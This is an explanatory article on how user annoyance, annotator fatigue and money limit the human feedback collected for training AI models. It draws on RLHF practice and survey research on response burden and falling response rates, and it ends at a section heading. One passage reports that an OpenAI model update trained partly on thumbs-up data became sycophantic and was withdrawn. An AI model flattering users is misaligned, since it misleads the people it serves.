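# How annoyance and fatigue limit the human feedback collected for AI training

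## Human feedback and what it costs to ask for it

In AI training, human feedback is any judgement a person makes about a system's output that developers use to train the system. For example, a person might mark the better of two chatbot answers, score an answer, or rewrite it. Developers rely on these judgements because most people can recognise a helpful or tactful reply, but nobody can write a formula for one.

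Each of these judgements takes a person's time and attention, and people who get too many requests refuse, drop out or start answering carelessly. Doubling the number of requests may therefore not double the feedback. Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the evidence comes from them.

### From a judgement to a trained system

A chatbot starts as a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write responses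 like those that scored well.

Human judgements supply some of those reward signals, though almost never directly. A person could in principle score every response during training. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, explain why this fails: people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores, their time is expensive, and the algorithm needs far more scores than they could ever provide. Developers instead train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer, and let it do the scoring. This arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and for a chatbot its cycle looks roughly like this:

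1. The system produces outputs, and the developer stores them.
2. The developer selects outputs to ask about, usually as pairs that answer the same prompt.
3. People look at each pair and mark the one they prefer.
4. The developer trains the reward model on the marked pairs.
5. The developer trains the system to score well on the reward model. The system now produces new outputs, and the cycle starts again.

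Only the third step needs a person to answer a question, and Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues found that researchers had studied that step least. Developers repeatedly need new answers because old judgements lose some of their value. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data work best when the outputs come from the model in training or a closely related model. A new model's writing differs from that of earlier models, so the developer needs people to judge it.

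Comparisons contain no scores, yet the reward model has to give each output one. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, presents as the most common basis for training reward models. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

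If A and B have equal scores, the reward model gives a 50% probability that the person will choose A. That rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With A two points ahead, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B.

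When a rater carelessly clicks on the worse output, training shifts the reward model's scores in the wrong direction, and the shift is largest for pairs the model had already ranked correctly.

### Comparisons, ratings, corrections and demonstrations

Comparisons dominate because they are easy to give. According to Lambert, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparisons are also generally easier than ratings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), because the other output gives the person a fixed point of reference. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so a reward model trained on comparisons may credit the wrong feature of the preferred output.

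Other forms of feedback strike the bargain differently:

- A rating is a score for a single output, such as a mark from 1 to 5 or a thumbs-up. It takes a moment, but the person has to hold a standard steady from one output to the next.
- A ranking puts several outputs in order. It tells the developer more than a single comparison does and demands more thought. On language tasks the extra outputs can be worth it, because the person has to read the context only once.
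- A correction is an improved version of a flawed output. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes both explicit corrections and physical ones, such as pushing a robot's arm into the right position.
- A demonstration is an example of good behaviour that the person produces from scratch, for the system to imitate. Here the person has to be able to do the task, which a judge of other people's work does not.

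The number of labels is a poor measure of how much work a training method requires from people, because one label may take much longer than another. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues object to the habit of ranking methods by this number and recommend measuring people's time as well. They cite an experiment in which people also marked the part of an image that had influenced their label. This took little extra effort, and the system needed fewer labels to learn.

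### Users and annotators

This feedback comes from two groups, users and annotators. Users come to an AI product for their own purposes and may see a request for feedback, either thumb buttons under an answer or, occasionally, two answers side by side with a question about which is better. Developers or data companies recruit annotators, also called raters or labellers, and usually pay them to give judgements for training data.

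Current models draw on feedback from both users and workers. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the training material for its model Claude Opus 5 includes preference data, and chats may enter training when a user presses a thumb or feedback button. The model's system card, which documents its training and testing, describes workers from data work platforms who help through "preference selection", meaning comparisons. Neither document gives a volume for either group. A feedback button also doesn't prove that a company trains on the result. Lambert notes that some products use the answers only to evaluate one model against another.

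Users ask questions that no annotator would think of, on subjects an annotator may know nothing about. They are also much harder to supervise, because a company can check the work of people it hires but has to infer from a user's choices whether the user was paying attention. To infer this, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users pairs of answers, one of which comes from a stronger model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while inattentive ones might pick either with equal probability.

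Apart from the problem of attention, user feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal, among other changes. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company believed the new signal had contributed, because users' feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer.

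### Annoyance, fatigue and money

A developer who wants more human feedback can run into at least three separate problems. People often call feedback "costly" without saying which problem they mean.

Annoyance is unwillingness to receive a request. It can begin with the first request, before the person has answered anything, and the person usually doesn't respond. Fatigue is a decline in effort or accuracy after many questions. Tired people still answer, but their answers get worse. For example, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe "straightlining", in which someone picks the same option repeatedly, whatever the question. Money cost is what the developer pays for judgements, including wages, fees to data companies and staff time. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract for preference data.

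Annoyance and fatigue can easily occur separately. A user who closes a feedback window unread is annoyed but not tired, and asking them cost the company almost nothing. An annotator at the end of a long shift may be exhausted without resenting the next question, since answering questions is the job. A rest break may help the annotator, but it does nothing for a user who never wanted the question.

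Higher pay also doesn't simply remove annoyance and fatigue. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues report observations from online labelling work that higher wages raise the quantity of work but not its quality, and they call the research on incentives mixed. They knew of no study that had tried to measure fatigue in reinforcement learning, so they relied on survey research. Their warning about tired annotators is therefore more a reasonable inference from questionnaires than a finding about RLHF.

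### Counting usable judgements

A simple identity shows where each constraint acts:

usable judgements = people asked × requests per person × response rate × share of answers that are usable

The response rate is the number of people who answer divided by the number of eligible people asked. Here each person gets several requests, so the rate in the identity must be calculated per request.

Suppose a company asks each of its 1,000,000 users for feedback 4 times. If users answer 2% of these 4,000,000 requests and 70% of the answers are usable, the company gets 80,000 answers, of which 56,000 are usable. The other 3,920,000 requests give the company nothing, though each may still have annoyed a user.

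Annoyance lowers the response rate. Over time, it may also shrink the number of people a company can ask, if irritated users turn off the requests or leave. Fatigue lowers the share of responses that are usable. Financial cost limits the number of people asked and the requests per person, but mainly for annotators. They answer nearly every request while they stay in the job, and the developer pays for every hour. Users respond less often, but one more request costs the company almost nothing, so its budget gives it no reason to send fewer.

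The four factors are not independent. Suppose the same invented company doubles its requests to 8 per user. If nothing else changed, it would collect 112,000 usable judgements. If the response rate fell to 1.2% and the usable share to 65%, it would collect 62,400, only 11% more than before, with twice the interruptions. If the response rate fell to 1%, with the same usable share, it would collect 52,000, fewer than the 56,000 it started with. Doubling the requests yields more usable judgements only if the response rate multiplied by the usable share stays above half its old value. Whether real response rates fall that fast has to be measured.

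The identity also doesn't account for who answers. The 80,000 answers in the example come from at most 80,000 people, or 8% of the users, and from as few as 20,000 if the same people answer every time. If their tastes differ from those of other users, the reward model will learn the tastes of the people who answer. Survey researchers call this error nonresponse bias, and collecting more answers does not correct it.

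Some answers are unusable even when nobody is tired. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs of texts. After overlong texts were removed, 26.32% of the judgements were ties, which the training procedure ignored. A tie can be an honest answer, and whether it is usable depends on the method; some methods treat it as a vote for both sides. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which collected users' votes on pairs of AI-built websites, also dropped ties, and kept a vote only if the user had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the sites. A time limit is a crude measure of attention, but developers have few better options because careless answers look much like honest disagreement. In one early study that Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite, the researchers themselves agreed on only 60% of a small set of language judgements.

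### How large the datasets are

Published datasets give some idea of scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a set of judgements by paid annotators in five countries, and compares it with two older collections, Anthropic's HH (2022) and PRISM (2024). *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports totals up to February 2026 for a public website run by the French government, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The averages in the last column were calculated by simple division.

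| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (2022, history) | 169,352 | 115 annotators | about 1,470 |
| PRISM (2024, history) | 27,172 | 1,500 annotators | about 18 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 annotators | about 65 |
| compar:IA (February 2026) | over 250,000 | over 300,000 visitors | about 0.8 |

The HH and compar:IA datasets are of the same order of magnitude, but HH collected a great many judgements from each of a few people, while compar:IA collected less than one vote per visitor. Fatigue and wages limit the first approach, and the second needs a huge audience. To keep visitors willing to take part, compar:IA requires no account and avoids technical language, though it doesn't pay them. About 5% of its conversations, with their votes, are left out of the published data because they seem to contain personal data.

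The numbers from compar:IA are probably higher than an ordinary product could expect. People go there to compare models, some of them as part of a class, so a request to vote hardly interrupts them. It would be more of an interruption for someone drafting a letter.

The largest collections of human feedback may well not be public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. He also expects that developers spend millions of dollars on data that never reach a final model, and that poor quality leads them to discard a larger share of the early batches in a contract than of the later ones.

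## How burdensome a request feels

People often decide whether to answer a request before they know what answering involves, so they judge it by its burden, meaning how much effort, time and strain it seems to demand. Survey researchers have worried about burden since the 1920s, but they have struggled to measure it, and their experiments have produced conflicting results on whether long questionnaires or frequent ones feel more burdensome.

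### The parts of burden

Much of the later research starts from a 1978 paper by the American survey researcher Norman Bradburn. He named four sources of burden: the length of an interview, the effort it takes, the stress it causes and how often people are interviewed. These can vary independently. For example, a question about a recent death in the family takes seconds to answer but may be very stressful. Bradburn also argued that burden depends on how a person perceives the task, and that people will accept more of it if they think the data are important.

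Yan and Williams (2022), in *Response Burden*, object that Bradburn and most of his successors treated burden as a single overall result, when it probably rises and falls over the course of a survey. They distinguish three kinds by when a person feels them:

- Initial burden is what a person expects when a new request arrives, and it affects whether they take part. It depends on the announced length and the look of the questionnaire, but also on the person's interest in the topic and opinion of the sponsor.
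- Cumulative burden builds up while the person answers. Difficult or sensitive questions raise it. It can lead people to skip questions, quit, or satisfice, which means giving an answer that is good enough to get past the question instead of working out the best one.
- Continued burden, which they also call continuous burden, affects people whom a survey invites back for another round. It depends on what they remember of the last round, and it influences whether they return.

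People can misremember how long something took, and according to peak–end theory, they judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moments. Yan and Williams therefore hypothesize that people will remember a survey more favorably if it starts with the hardest questions and ends with easy ones than if the order is reversed.

### Why studies of length disagree

Longer questionnaires often get no fewer responses than shorter ones, which is not what we would expect if burden puts people off. Yan and Williams cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies that measured length in pages, and only six of the studies found a lower response to longer questionnaires. Bogen found similarly mixed results in *The Effect of Questionnaire Length on Response Rates*, an older review from the US Census Bureau. In one mail experiment, 41% of students returned a one-page questionnaire, 46% a three-page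 one and 22% a five-page one. In another, researchers spread the same questions over three, six or nine pages by changing the spacing. The nine-page version had the highest response rate, at 39.4%, compared with 27.5% for the three-page version.

More recent evidence also points to a small effect. *Surely Shorter is Better?* describes a 2021 experiment in Austria that compared the full European Social Survey questionnaire, estimated to take 50 minutes, with a 35-minute version. The difference in response rates was statistically significant but small.

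Separating the three kinds of burden helps explain some of this. Length can affect the first decision only if people know it. They can see how thick a mailed questionnaire is, but Bogen cites a large in-person survey in which only about a quarter of people asked the interviewer how long it would take. The spacing experiment added pages but no questions, so the longer version may simply have been easier to read.

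Interest in the topic also complicates the comparison. In one long-running American survey of young people, those with longer interviews were generally no more likely to drop out, and were sometimes less likely to. This may be because interested people have more to say. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same families repeatedly, provided a better test in 1973 when it shortened its interview for everyone, after which dropout fell.

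Yan and Williams conclude that researchers should consider people's attitudes, not just length and response. This seems right, but their framework includes so many factors that almost any result could fit it after the fact. It is more useful as a list of what an experiment should hold constant.

### Minutes, item counts and direct questions

The easiest way to measure a survey's burden is by what it requires of people. *What Does it Mean to be Burdened?* (Kaplan and Holzberg, 2019) lists objective measures such as the number of questions, the frequency of the survey, and the time people spend reading instructions and gathering data. To learn how burdensome the survey felt, researchers have to ask respondents, usually with a rating scale from "not at all burdensome" to "extremely burdensome".

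Some researchers infer burden from people's attitudes to the survey, or from the supposed effects of burden, such as unwillingness to do another interview, rather than ask people how burdensome the survey felt. Inferring burden from those effects is circular if the aim is to find out whether burden causes refusal. Yan and Williams accept only people's answers to the explicit question as a direct measure of felt burden.

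People can find a survey much more or less burdensome than its number of questions would suggest. Yu, Fricker and Kopp, in *Can Survey Instructions Relieve Respondent Burden?*, tested this in 2015 with 544 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half got a survey of 24 questions and half got one of 42. After the first six questions, the researchers told a third of them that they would get a long version with extra questions, and another third that they would get a short version. The rest saw no message. The researchers assigned these messages at random, so many people who read that their survey was long had the short one.

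People rated the survey as more burdensome if they had more questions or had read that theirs was the long version rather than the short one. The time they spent made no difference to their ratings. However, the average participant spent only about three minutes on the questions and found the survey less than "slightly burdensome", so time may well matter more in longer surveys.

The message also affected how many people stayed. Immediately after it, 10.3% of those told to expect the long version (18 people) quit, giving up their payment, compared with 6.7% of those promised the short version (12) and 2.6% of those who saw no message (5). These counts are small, but even people promised the short version quit more often than those who saw no message.

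People who write questions about burden may not mean the same thing by it as the people who answer them. Yu and colleagues asked participants to name activities that were extremely, somewhat and not at all burdensome. Cooking, cleaning and looking after children appeared repeatedly at all three levels. Katz (2022) used focus groups to study reactions to the American Community Survey, and notes that agencies rely on burden questions even though there has been little qualitative research of this kind on household surveys.

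The 1982 dissertation *The dimensions and correlates of respondent burden in personal interviews* suggests that whether a survey seems worthwhile may matter more to respondents than how long it takes. It analysed how people in suburban Philadelphia reacted to interviews of 25 or 75 minutes. Some were interviewed twice, ten months apart. The analysis grouped together reactions that tended to occur in the same people. The largest group, which accounted for 48% of the shared variation, concerned whether the survey was interesting, important or useful. Concerns about time accounted for 14% and privacy for 10%. Longer interviews increased only the concerns about time, and a second interview had no significant effect on any of the three. The percentages depend on which questions the reaction form included, so they don't measure precisely how much more usefulness matters than time.

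### Whether felt burden predicts refusal

Announced length seems to affect the decision to start a web survey. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) announced on the opening page that the questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and its actual length matched. Longer announced lengths lowered participation, as they had expected. Yu and colleagues object that this design cannot separate announced length from actual length. The objection is fair for anything people did later in the survey, but people deciding whether to start knew only the announced length.

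An experiment by Sharp and Frankel, published in 1983, gave a different result for face-to-face interviews. Bogen reports that they compared interviews of 25 and 75 minutes. People often gave the time required as their reason for refusing, but the actual length hardly seemed to matter. In both groups, about 38% of refusals came after the interviewer had mentioned the length. Perhaps an interviewer at the door can persuade people to take part, and people feel more pressure to be polite than they would with a web page.

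Sharp and Frankel also asked people whether they would agree to another interview a year later. After the short interview, 13% said they would not, compared with 27% after the long one. When the time came, 88% of the short-interview group and 85% of the long-interview group took part. If these percentages have the same base, at least 12 in every 100 people in the long-interview group said they would refuse and then took part anyway. The long interview roughly doubled the share of people who said they would refuse but had very little effect on how many took part. *Longer interviews may not affect subsequent survey participation propensity* (Lynn, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion.

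Other evidence is mixed. Yan and Williams cite several panel studies in which people who felt more burdened were less likely to return, and a web survey in which ratings of burden were related to quitting partway through. *An analysis of the relationship between survey burden and nonresponse* examined American farms that the Department of Agriculture contacts for many surveys. More frequent contact did not consistently reduce response, and the effects that appeared were often small.

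So how burdensome people find an interview gives some indication of whether they will refuse the next one, but what they say they will do next year is a poor guide. These surveys also provide little evidence about feedback requests made ten minutes apart, because their respondents had a year to forget the previous interview.

### Longer questionnaires or more of them

Experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to answer questions about what they are doing and feeling, is the closest survey equivalent to repeated feedback requests. For *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden, compliance*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to answer 30 or 60 questions three, six or nine times a day for 14 days. The phone beeped at unpredictable times, and students had 90 seconds to start. Each time, they rated how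 much effort the questionnaire took and how much the beep had disturbed them.

The researchers expected both longer and more frequent questionnaires to cause problems, but only longer ones did. Students given 60 questions at a time felt more burdened, completed fewer of the questionnaires and answered more carelessly than those given 30. Yet students with the shorter questionnaire could face more questions in a day, since 30 questions nine times a day makes 270 and 60 questions three times a day makes 180.

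In two separate experiments, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021, *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*) found that nine questionnaires a day felt more burdensome than three, but 82 questions felt no more burdensome than 33. An earlier experiment by Stone and colleagues, with chronic pain patients, also found that asking more often increased the burden.

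| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Felt burden | Share of questionnaires completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues (2003, history) | 91 patients, including a control group | 3, 6 or 12 times a day | Higher with frequency | No change |
| Eisele and colleagues, frequency | 163 students | 3, 6 or 9 times a day | No change | No change |
| Eisele and colleagues, length | The same 163 students | 30 or 60 questions | Higher with length | Lower with length |
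| Hasselhorn and colleagues, Study 1 | 313 students | 3 or 9 times a day | Higher with frequency | No change |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues, Study 2 | 282 students | 33 or 82 questions | No change | No change |

Pay might explain part of the disagreement. Eisele and colleagues gave students vouchers worth 40, 60 or 80 euros depending on how many times a day the phone beeped, but nothing extra for the longer questionnaire. Hasselhorn and colleagues paid both frequency groups the same, since the groups swapped schedules after the first week, and found that higher frequency did raise burden. This is only a guess from two studies that differed in other ways too, and it doesn't explain why 82 questions felt no worse than 33.

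This evidence does not clearly show whether length or frequency matters more to how burdened people feel. The findings on completion were more consistent. Sending questionnaires more often did not reduce the share people completed, even where it made them feel more burdened, and the response rate held up when the number of requests tripled. Three further experiments that Eisele and colleagues review also found that completion did not fall with more frequent questionnaires, although one meta-analysis of mental health studies found that it did.

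These results may not apply to chatbot users. The participants had volunteered, most knew roughly how many prompts to expect, and the students in the newer experiments were paid. A user who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet hasn't agreed to answer requests for feedback. The results probably apply better to paid annotators.

### One click and two long answers

A company may count a thumbs-up and a choice between two long answers as one request each, but the choice takes much longer. A user who presses a thumb button has usually read the answer already, so the request adds a second or two. If each answer has 400 words and a person reads 240 words a minute, choosing between two answers adds about 1 minute 40 seconds for a user, who has to read the second answer. An annotator who has seen neither answer needs more than three minutes. Even if a comparison is easier to judge than a rating, it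 still requires reading both answers.

In Bradburn's terms, the two requests are equally frequent but differ greatly in length and effort. A limit on the number of requests would count them equally. Users can also see the difference immediately, just as they would notice a thick questionnaire in the post, and may close the comparison without reading it.

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues recommend measuring people's time, which would be better than counting requests but still an incomplete measure of burden. Yan and Williams cite psychological studies in which people were more motivated by intricate and challenging tasks, so an interesting comparison might feel less burdensome than a dull rating. If usefulness matters as much as the Philadelphia interviews suggest, even one click may feel like a waste to a user who doesn't know how it will be used. A developer would have to ask users how a request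 felt, which would add another request.

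## Why fewer people answer

The US Current Population Survey has a long, well-documented record of falling response rates. The Census Bureau conducts it every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses it to calculate the unemployment rate. About 90% of eligible households answered in 2013, but only 64% did in November 2025, even though an interview takes about ten minutes. The burden of answering can explain only part of this decline, and probably a small part.

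### Falling response rates

According to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, the survey's interviewers try to reach about 60,000 randomly selected households each month. They interview each household once a month for four months, then, after an eight-month break, once a month for four more. They usually visit in person for the first interview, prefer to do so for the fifth, and mostly telephone for the others. A household that refuses in its first month still counts towards the response rate in its second.

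Miller and Pitts, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, trace the decline in *More than Missing Data*. The response rate fell by about 1.1 percentage points a year, from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020. It dropped to 70.2% early in the Covid pandemic, recovered to 79% by September 2020, then fell by more than 2 points a year. A federal government shutdown cancelled the October 2025 survey. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* reports a rate of 64% for that November, the lowest in recent history.

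The rate has recovered slightly since then. According to Miller and Pitts, it was 3 points lower in February 2026 than in September 2025. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, puts the September rate at 69%, which implies about 66% for February. In April, BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) put the rate in the upper 60s.

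Response rates for other surveys have fallen too. In the table below, the Consumer Expenditure Survey figures come from The Economist's *Bad government statistics can cost the economy billions*, and those for American employers come from GAO. The Korean figures are 100% minus the share of households that were absent or refused, which comes from *Gifts and publicity are not enough* (Kim, 2026), a Korean-language news report.

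| Survey | Earlier response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| US Current Population Survey | 87% (2015) | 69% (September 2025) |
| US Consumer Expenditure Survey | 68% | 40% (a decade later) |
| US survey of employers | 62% (2015) | 42% (2025) |
| Korean household income and spending survey | 69.4% (2021) | 54.1% (first half of 2026) |
| Korean labour force survey | 89.1% (2021) | 86.1% (2026) |
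| Korean household finance survey | 90.3% (2021) | 91.9% (2026) |

Response rates in the Korean surveys diverged widely over the same five years, and one rose. A nationwide loss of trust or a change in how people live cannot fully explain this, so something about the individual surveys must matter too.

### What the evidence says about causes

Some people don't respond because interviewers can't reach them. BLS attributes nonresponse in the CPS mainly to privacy concerns, difficulty making contact, and people being unavailable when an interviewer reaches them. It adds that people have become harder to reach in person and by telephone. Response is lowest in months 1 and 5, when interviewers have to find someone at home for the first time or after a long gap. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) relays the Bureau's statement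 that interviewers now need more contacts to reach the sample size they want. Korea's statistics agency attributes nonresponse partly to smaller households. One-person households rose from 23.9% of all households in 2010 to 36.6% in 2025, and when someone who lives alone is out, nobody else is there to answer the door.

The 2025 shutdown gives a rough idea of how much the first contact matters. The Census Bureau normally sends households a letter before their first interview, but it sent none before the November survey, and the response rate fell by almost 5 percentage points from September. The missing letters can't be the whole explanation, because the Bureau resumed its normal procedures in December and new households still responded less than Miller and Pitts had predicted from the earlier trend. Of 13 monthly response rates for households that joined after the shutdown, 12 were below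 trend.

There is also evidence of distrust, but most of it concerns what people say they will do. The Los Angeles Times article *A quarter of California voters unsure they will respond to the next census* (2026) describes a poll in which 28% of registered voters were not certain their household would complete the 2030 census. About 43% had little or no confidence that the government would keep their answers private, even though the pollsters had mentioned that the law requires it. Among voters under 30, only 46% said they would definitely respond. The poll is better evidence of worry than of how many people will refuse, because most of the hesitant voters said they would "probably" take part, and earlier interview experiments found that many people who expected to refuse next time did not.

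The evidence that time burden explains falling response rates is mixed. According to BLS's *Household and establishment survey response rates*, a Consumer Expenditure interview takes about 65 minutes and a Current Population Survey (CPS) interview about 10. Over about a decade, the response rate fell by 28 percentage points for the Consumer Expenditure interview and 18 for the CPS. We would expect a larger drop for the longer survey if people had become less willing to give up their time. However, the surveys also cover different subjects, and two surveys are too few to separate the effect of length from that of other differences.

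Repeated interviews don't seem to have caused much of the fall. Miller and Pitts found no statistical difference in response between a household's first four interviews and its last four, either from 2012 to the start of the pandemic or from September 2020 to September 2025. Response is also generally higher in months 2 to 4 than in month 1, perhaps because people find the later telephone interviews easier or have got to know the interviewer.

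Another theory is that too many surveys now compete for people's attention. This is plausible, but neither BLS nor Brookings lists it among the main reasons fewer people answer. The study of heavily surveyed American farms gave it little support, but farms are an unusual group, so the theory remains largely untested.

### How much of the decline is due to burden

BLS doesn't report what share of nonresponse each cause accounts for, so there is no reliable percentage for burden, but the figures do rule out some explanations.

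Miller and Pitts estimate that the CPS response rate would now be above 75% if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The rate was about 66% in February 2026, so more than 9 points of the roughly 24-point fall since 2013 were in addition to the decline expected from that trend. GAO notes that the survey's questions have changed relatively little, and the schedule of eight interviews has not changed. A longer or more frequent survey therefore explains very little of the decline, and almost none of the sudden drops in 2020 and 2025.

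People may still find the same ten-minute interview more burdensome than they used to. This could explain some of the fall in response rates, but it is hard to distinguish from distrust or having less free time. Burden also cannot explain the missing responses from households that interviewers never reached.

### When a low response rate causes bias

A low response rate doesn't by itself make a result wrong. What matters is how many people are missing and how different they are:

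bias in the respondents' mean = nonresponse share × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

If r is the response rate, R the respondents' mean and N the nonrespondents' mean, then the mean for everyone is r × R + (1 − r) × N. Using R to estimate that mean gives a bias of (1 − r) × (R − N). If the two groups have the same mean, the bias is zero at any response rate.

If a company asks users whether they prefer short answers and 70% of those who respond say yes, it doesn't know what the others would have said. The table shows the error if 60% of the others would have said yes, and then the full range of possible results, from none of them saying yes to all of them doing so.

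| | 64% respond | 2% respond |
|---|---|---|
| Bias if 60% of nonrespondents prefer short answers | 3.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Possible share among all users | 44.8% to 80.8% | 1.4% to 99.4% |

With a 64% response rate, the company can at least rule out the more extreme possibilities, but with 2% it has to rely almost entirely on the assumption that the people who answered resemble everyone else. If it asked a million users and 20,000 answered, the usual 95% margin of error would be only about 0.6 points, while the bias in the example would still be 9.8 points.

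However, a 2% response rate doesn't always produce more bias than a 64% one. If respondents and nonrespondents differed by only 3 points, the bias at 2% would be 2.9 points, less than the 3.6 points at 64% in the table. Response rates and bias are also only loosely related in real surveys. BLS reports that recent research has not found nonresponse bias in the Consumer Expenditure interviews, despite their low response rate. For the CPS, Eggleston, Gonzalez and colleagues concluded in *Incorporating Administrative Data in Survey Weights* (2024) that any bias was about as large as the normal margin of error in the unemployment rate.

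The share of households answering the CPS's annual income supplement fell from 69.0% in 2019 to 62.0% in 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias in the 2025 Current Population Survey* (2025) linked addresses to tax records, which cover households whether or not they answered. It found no significant bias in median income from 2017 to 2019. Since 2020, the survey has overstated incomes by about 2% to 3%, because people who respond have tended to earn more than the population overall.

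The lower response rate alone probably cannot account for the increase in bias. Nonresponse rose from 31% to 38%, which would have increased the bias by less than a quarter if the difference between respondents and nonrespondents had stayed the same. Tax records show that the difference widened. The income supplement also shows that a 30% response rate is not a safe threshold, although Brookings cites an estimate that bias may not appear until response falls below that level.

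Survey answers can be inaccurate even when everyone responds. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 measures of income and benefits in the same supplement with official records. The largest source of bias was respondents who did not report income or benefits they had received. The researchers expect larger gains from more accurate answers than from higher response rates.

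### What raises response

Researchers can try to persuade people, pay them, ask for less or make answering easier. These surveys provide more evidence about persistence than about money.

GAO reports that in 2024, BLS had answers from about 60% of employers for its first monthly estimate and about 90% for the third, two months later. Waiting and following up added about 30 points, though these percentages must use a narrower base than the overall response rate, which was only 42% in 2025. Advance letters may also help, but judging by the shutdown, they add at most about 5 points, and probably less, since other things changed at the same time.

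Persistence yields less when interviewers need more visits or calls to complete each interview. But the last few answers may be especially valuable. A 2025 bill in the US House of Representatives proposed limiting the Census Bureau to two contact attempts for any survey. Statisticians objected, according to The Census Project's *Statisticians Warn House Bill Provision Would Drive up Census Costs* (2025), because the people hardest to reach matter most for reducing systematic error. The limit would spare people some annoyance but could leave a sample made up mostly of people who are easy to persuade.

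Payments are common, but these agencies have published little about how well they work. Brookings mentions small gift cards and prize draws without estimating their effect. BLS and the Census Bureau tried incentives in a 2025 field test and were still analysing the results in April 2026. Korea budgeted 22.3 billion won for gifts to survey participants in 2026, and absence and refusal in its income and spending survey still reached 45.9%, though they might have been higher without the gifts. Korea's parliamentary budget office argues that the agency relies too much on general measures such as gifts and publicity, and too little on approaches designed for the groups that refuse most often.

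Shorter questionnaires seem to help only a little, as the Austrian experiment showed, and a ten-minute survey leaves much less to cut.

A web form might attract people who don't want to talk to an interviewer, and BLS says some respondents have asked for one. GAO reports that BLS and the Census Bureau plan to introduce it in 2027, though funding constraints may delay it. The 2025 field test included 8,000 new respondents and 8,000 who had recently finished the CPS, but it was too small to measure whether people answer differently online. If they do, the form could change the measured unemployment rate even when the labour market stays the same. BLS therefore wants to run the new version alongside the old one for about 18 months, under a plan that would cost about $60 million a year.

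### Households and users

The government chooses CPS households at random, and an interviewer has to find someone at home. Someone using an AI product has already opened it, so reaching them is hardly a problem, but a request for feedback may interrupt what they are doing. They can ignore a feedback button without having to refuse anyone. They have already shared their conversation with the company, although they may still object to its use for training.

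The decline in survey response therefore cannot be used to predict how many users will rate a chatbot's answers. The bias formula and the Census Bureau's method of checking for bias still apply. A company often has usage records for both the people who respond to its requests and those who ignore them, so it can compare how often each group uses the product, in which languages and for what tasks. Weighting the responses can correct for these differences, but not for differences in taste that the records don't capture.

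## What fatigue does to answers

An answer from a tired person leaves no visible gap in the data, unlike a refusal. Experiments with long surveys show that people tend to report less as an interview goes on. The evidence on AI annotation is weaker, and one very large study of crowd workers found almost no loss of accuracy over months of work.

### How people save effort

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that AI developers should borrow methods from survey research. They start with how people answer questions. To answer carefully, a person has to understand the question, recall relevant information, combine it into a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the available answers. People can satisfice at any of these four steps, settling for an answer that is good enough. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers might read only the opening of each, or skip checking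 a doubtful fact, and then choose the one that looks more thorough.

Survey researchers look for several signs of satisficing, though each can have an innocent cause:

- **Skipped questions and "don't know" answers.** The person may really not know.
- **Identical answers.** These include straightlining and saying yes to every yes-or-no question. But the honest answer to several questions in a row can be the same.
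- **Faster responses.** People also get faster with practice.
- **Answers that avoid follow-up questions.** If a survey asks for details about every job a person reports, some people learn to report fewer jobs. Researchers call this motivated misreporting. Of course, some people do have only one job.

Fatigue probably makes all of these shortcuts more common. In Galesic and Bosnjak's web survey, people took more of them in longer questionnaires. But someone who never cared about a survey may take shortcuts from the first question, so to measure fatigue, researchers have to show that people answer the same question worse when it comes later.

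### Why question order must be random

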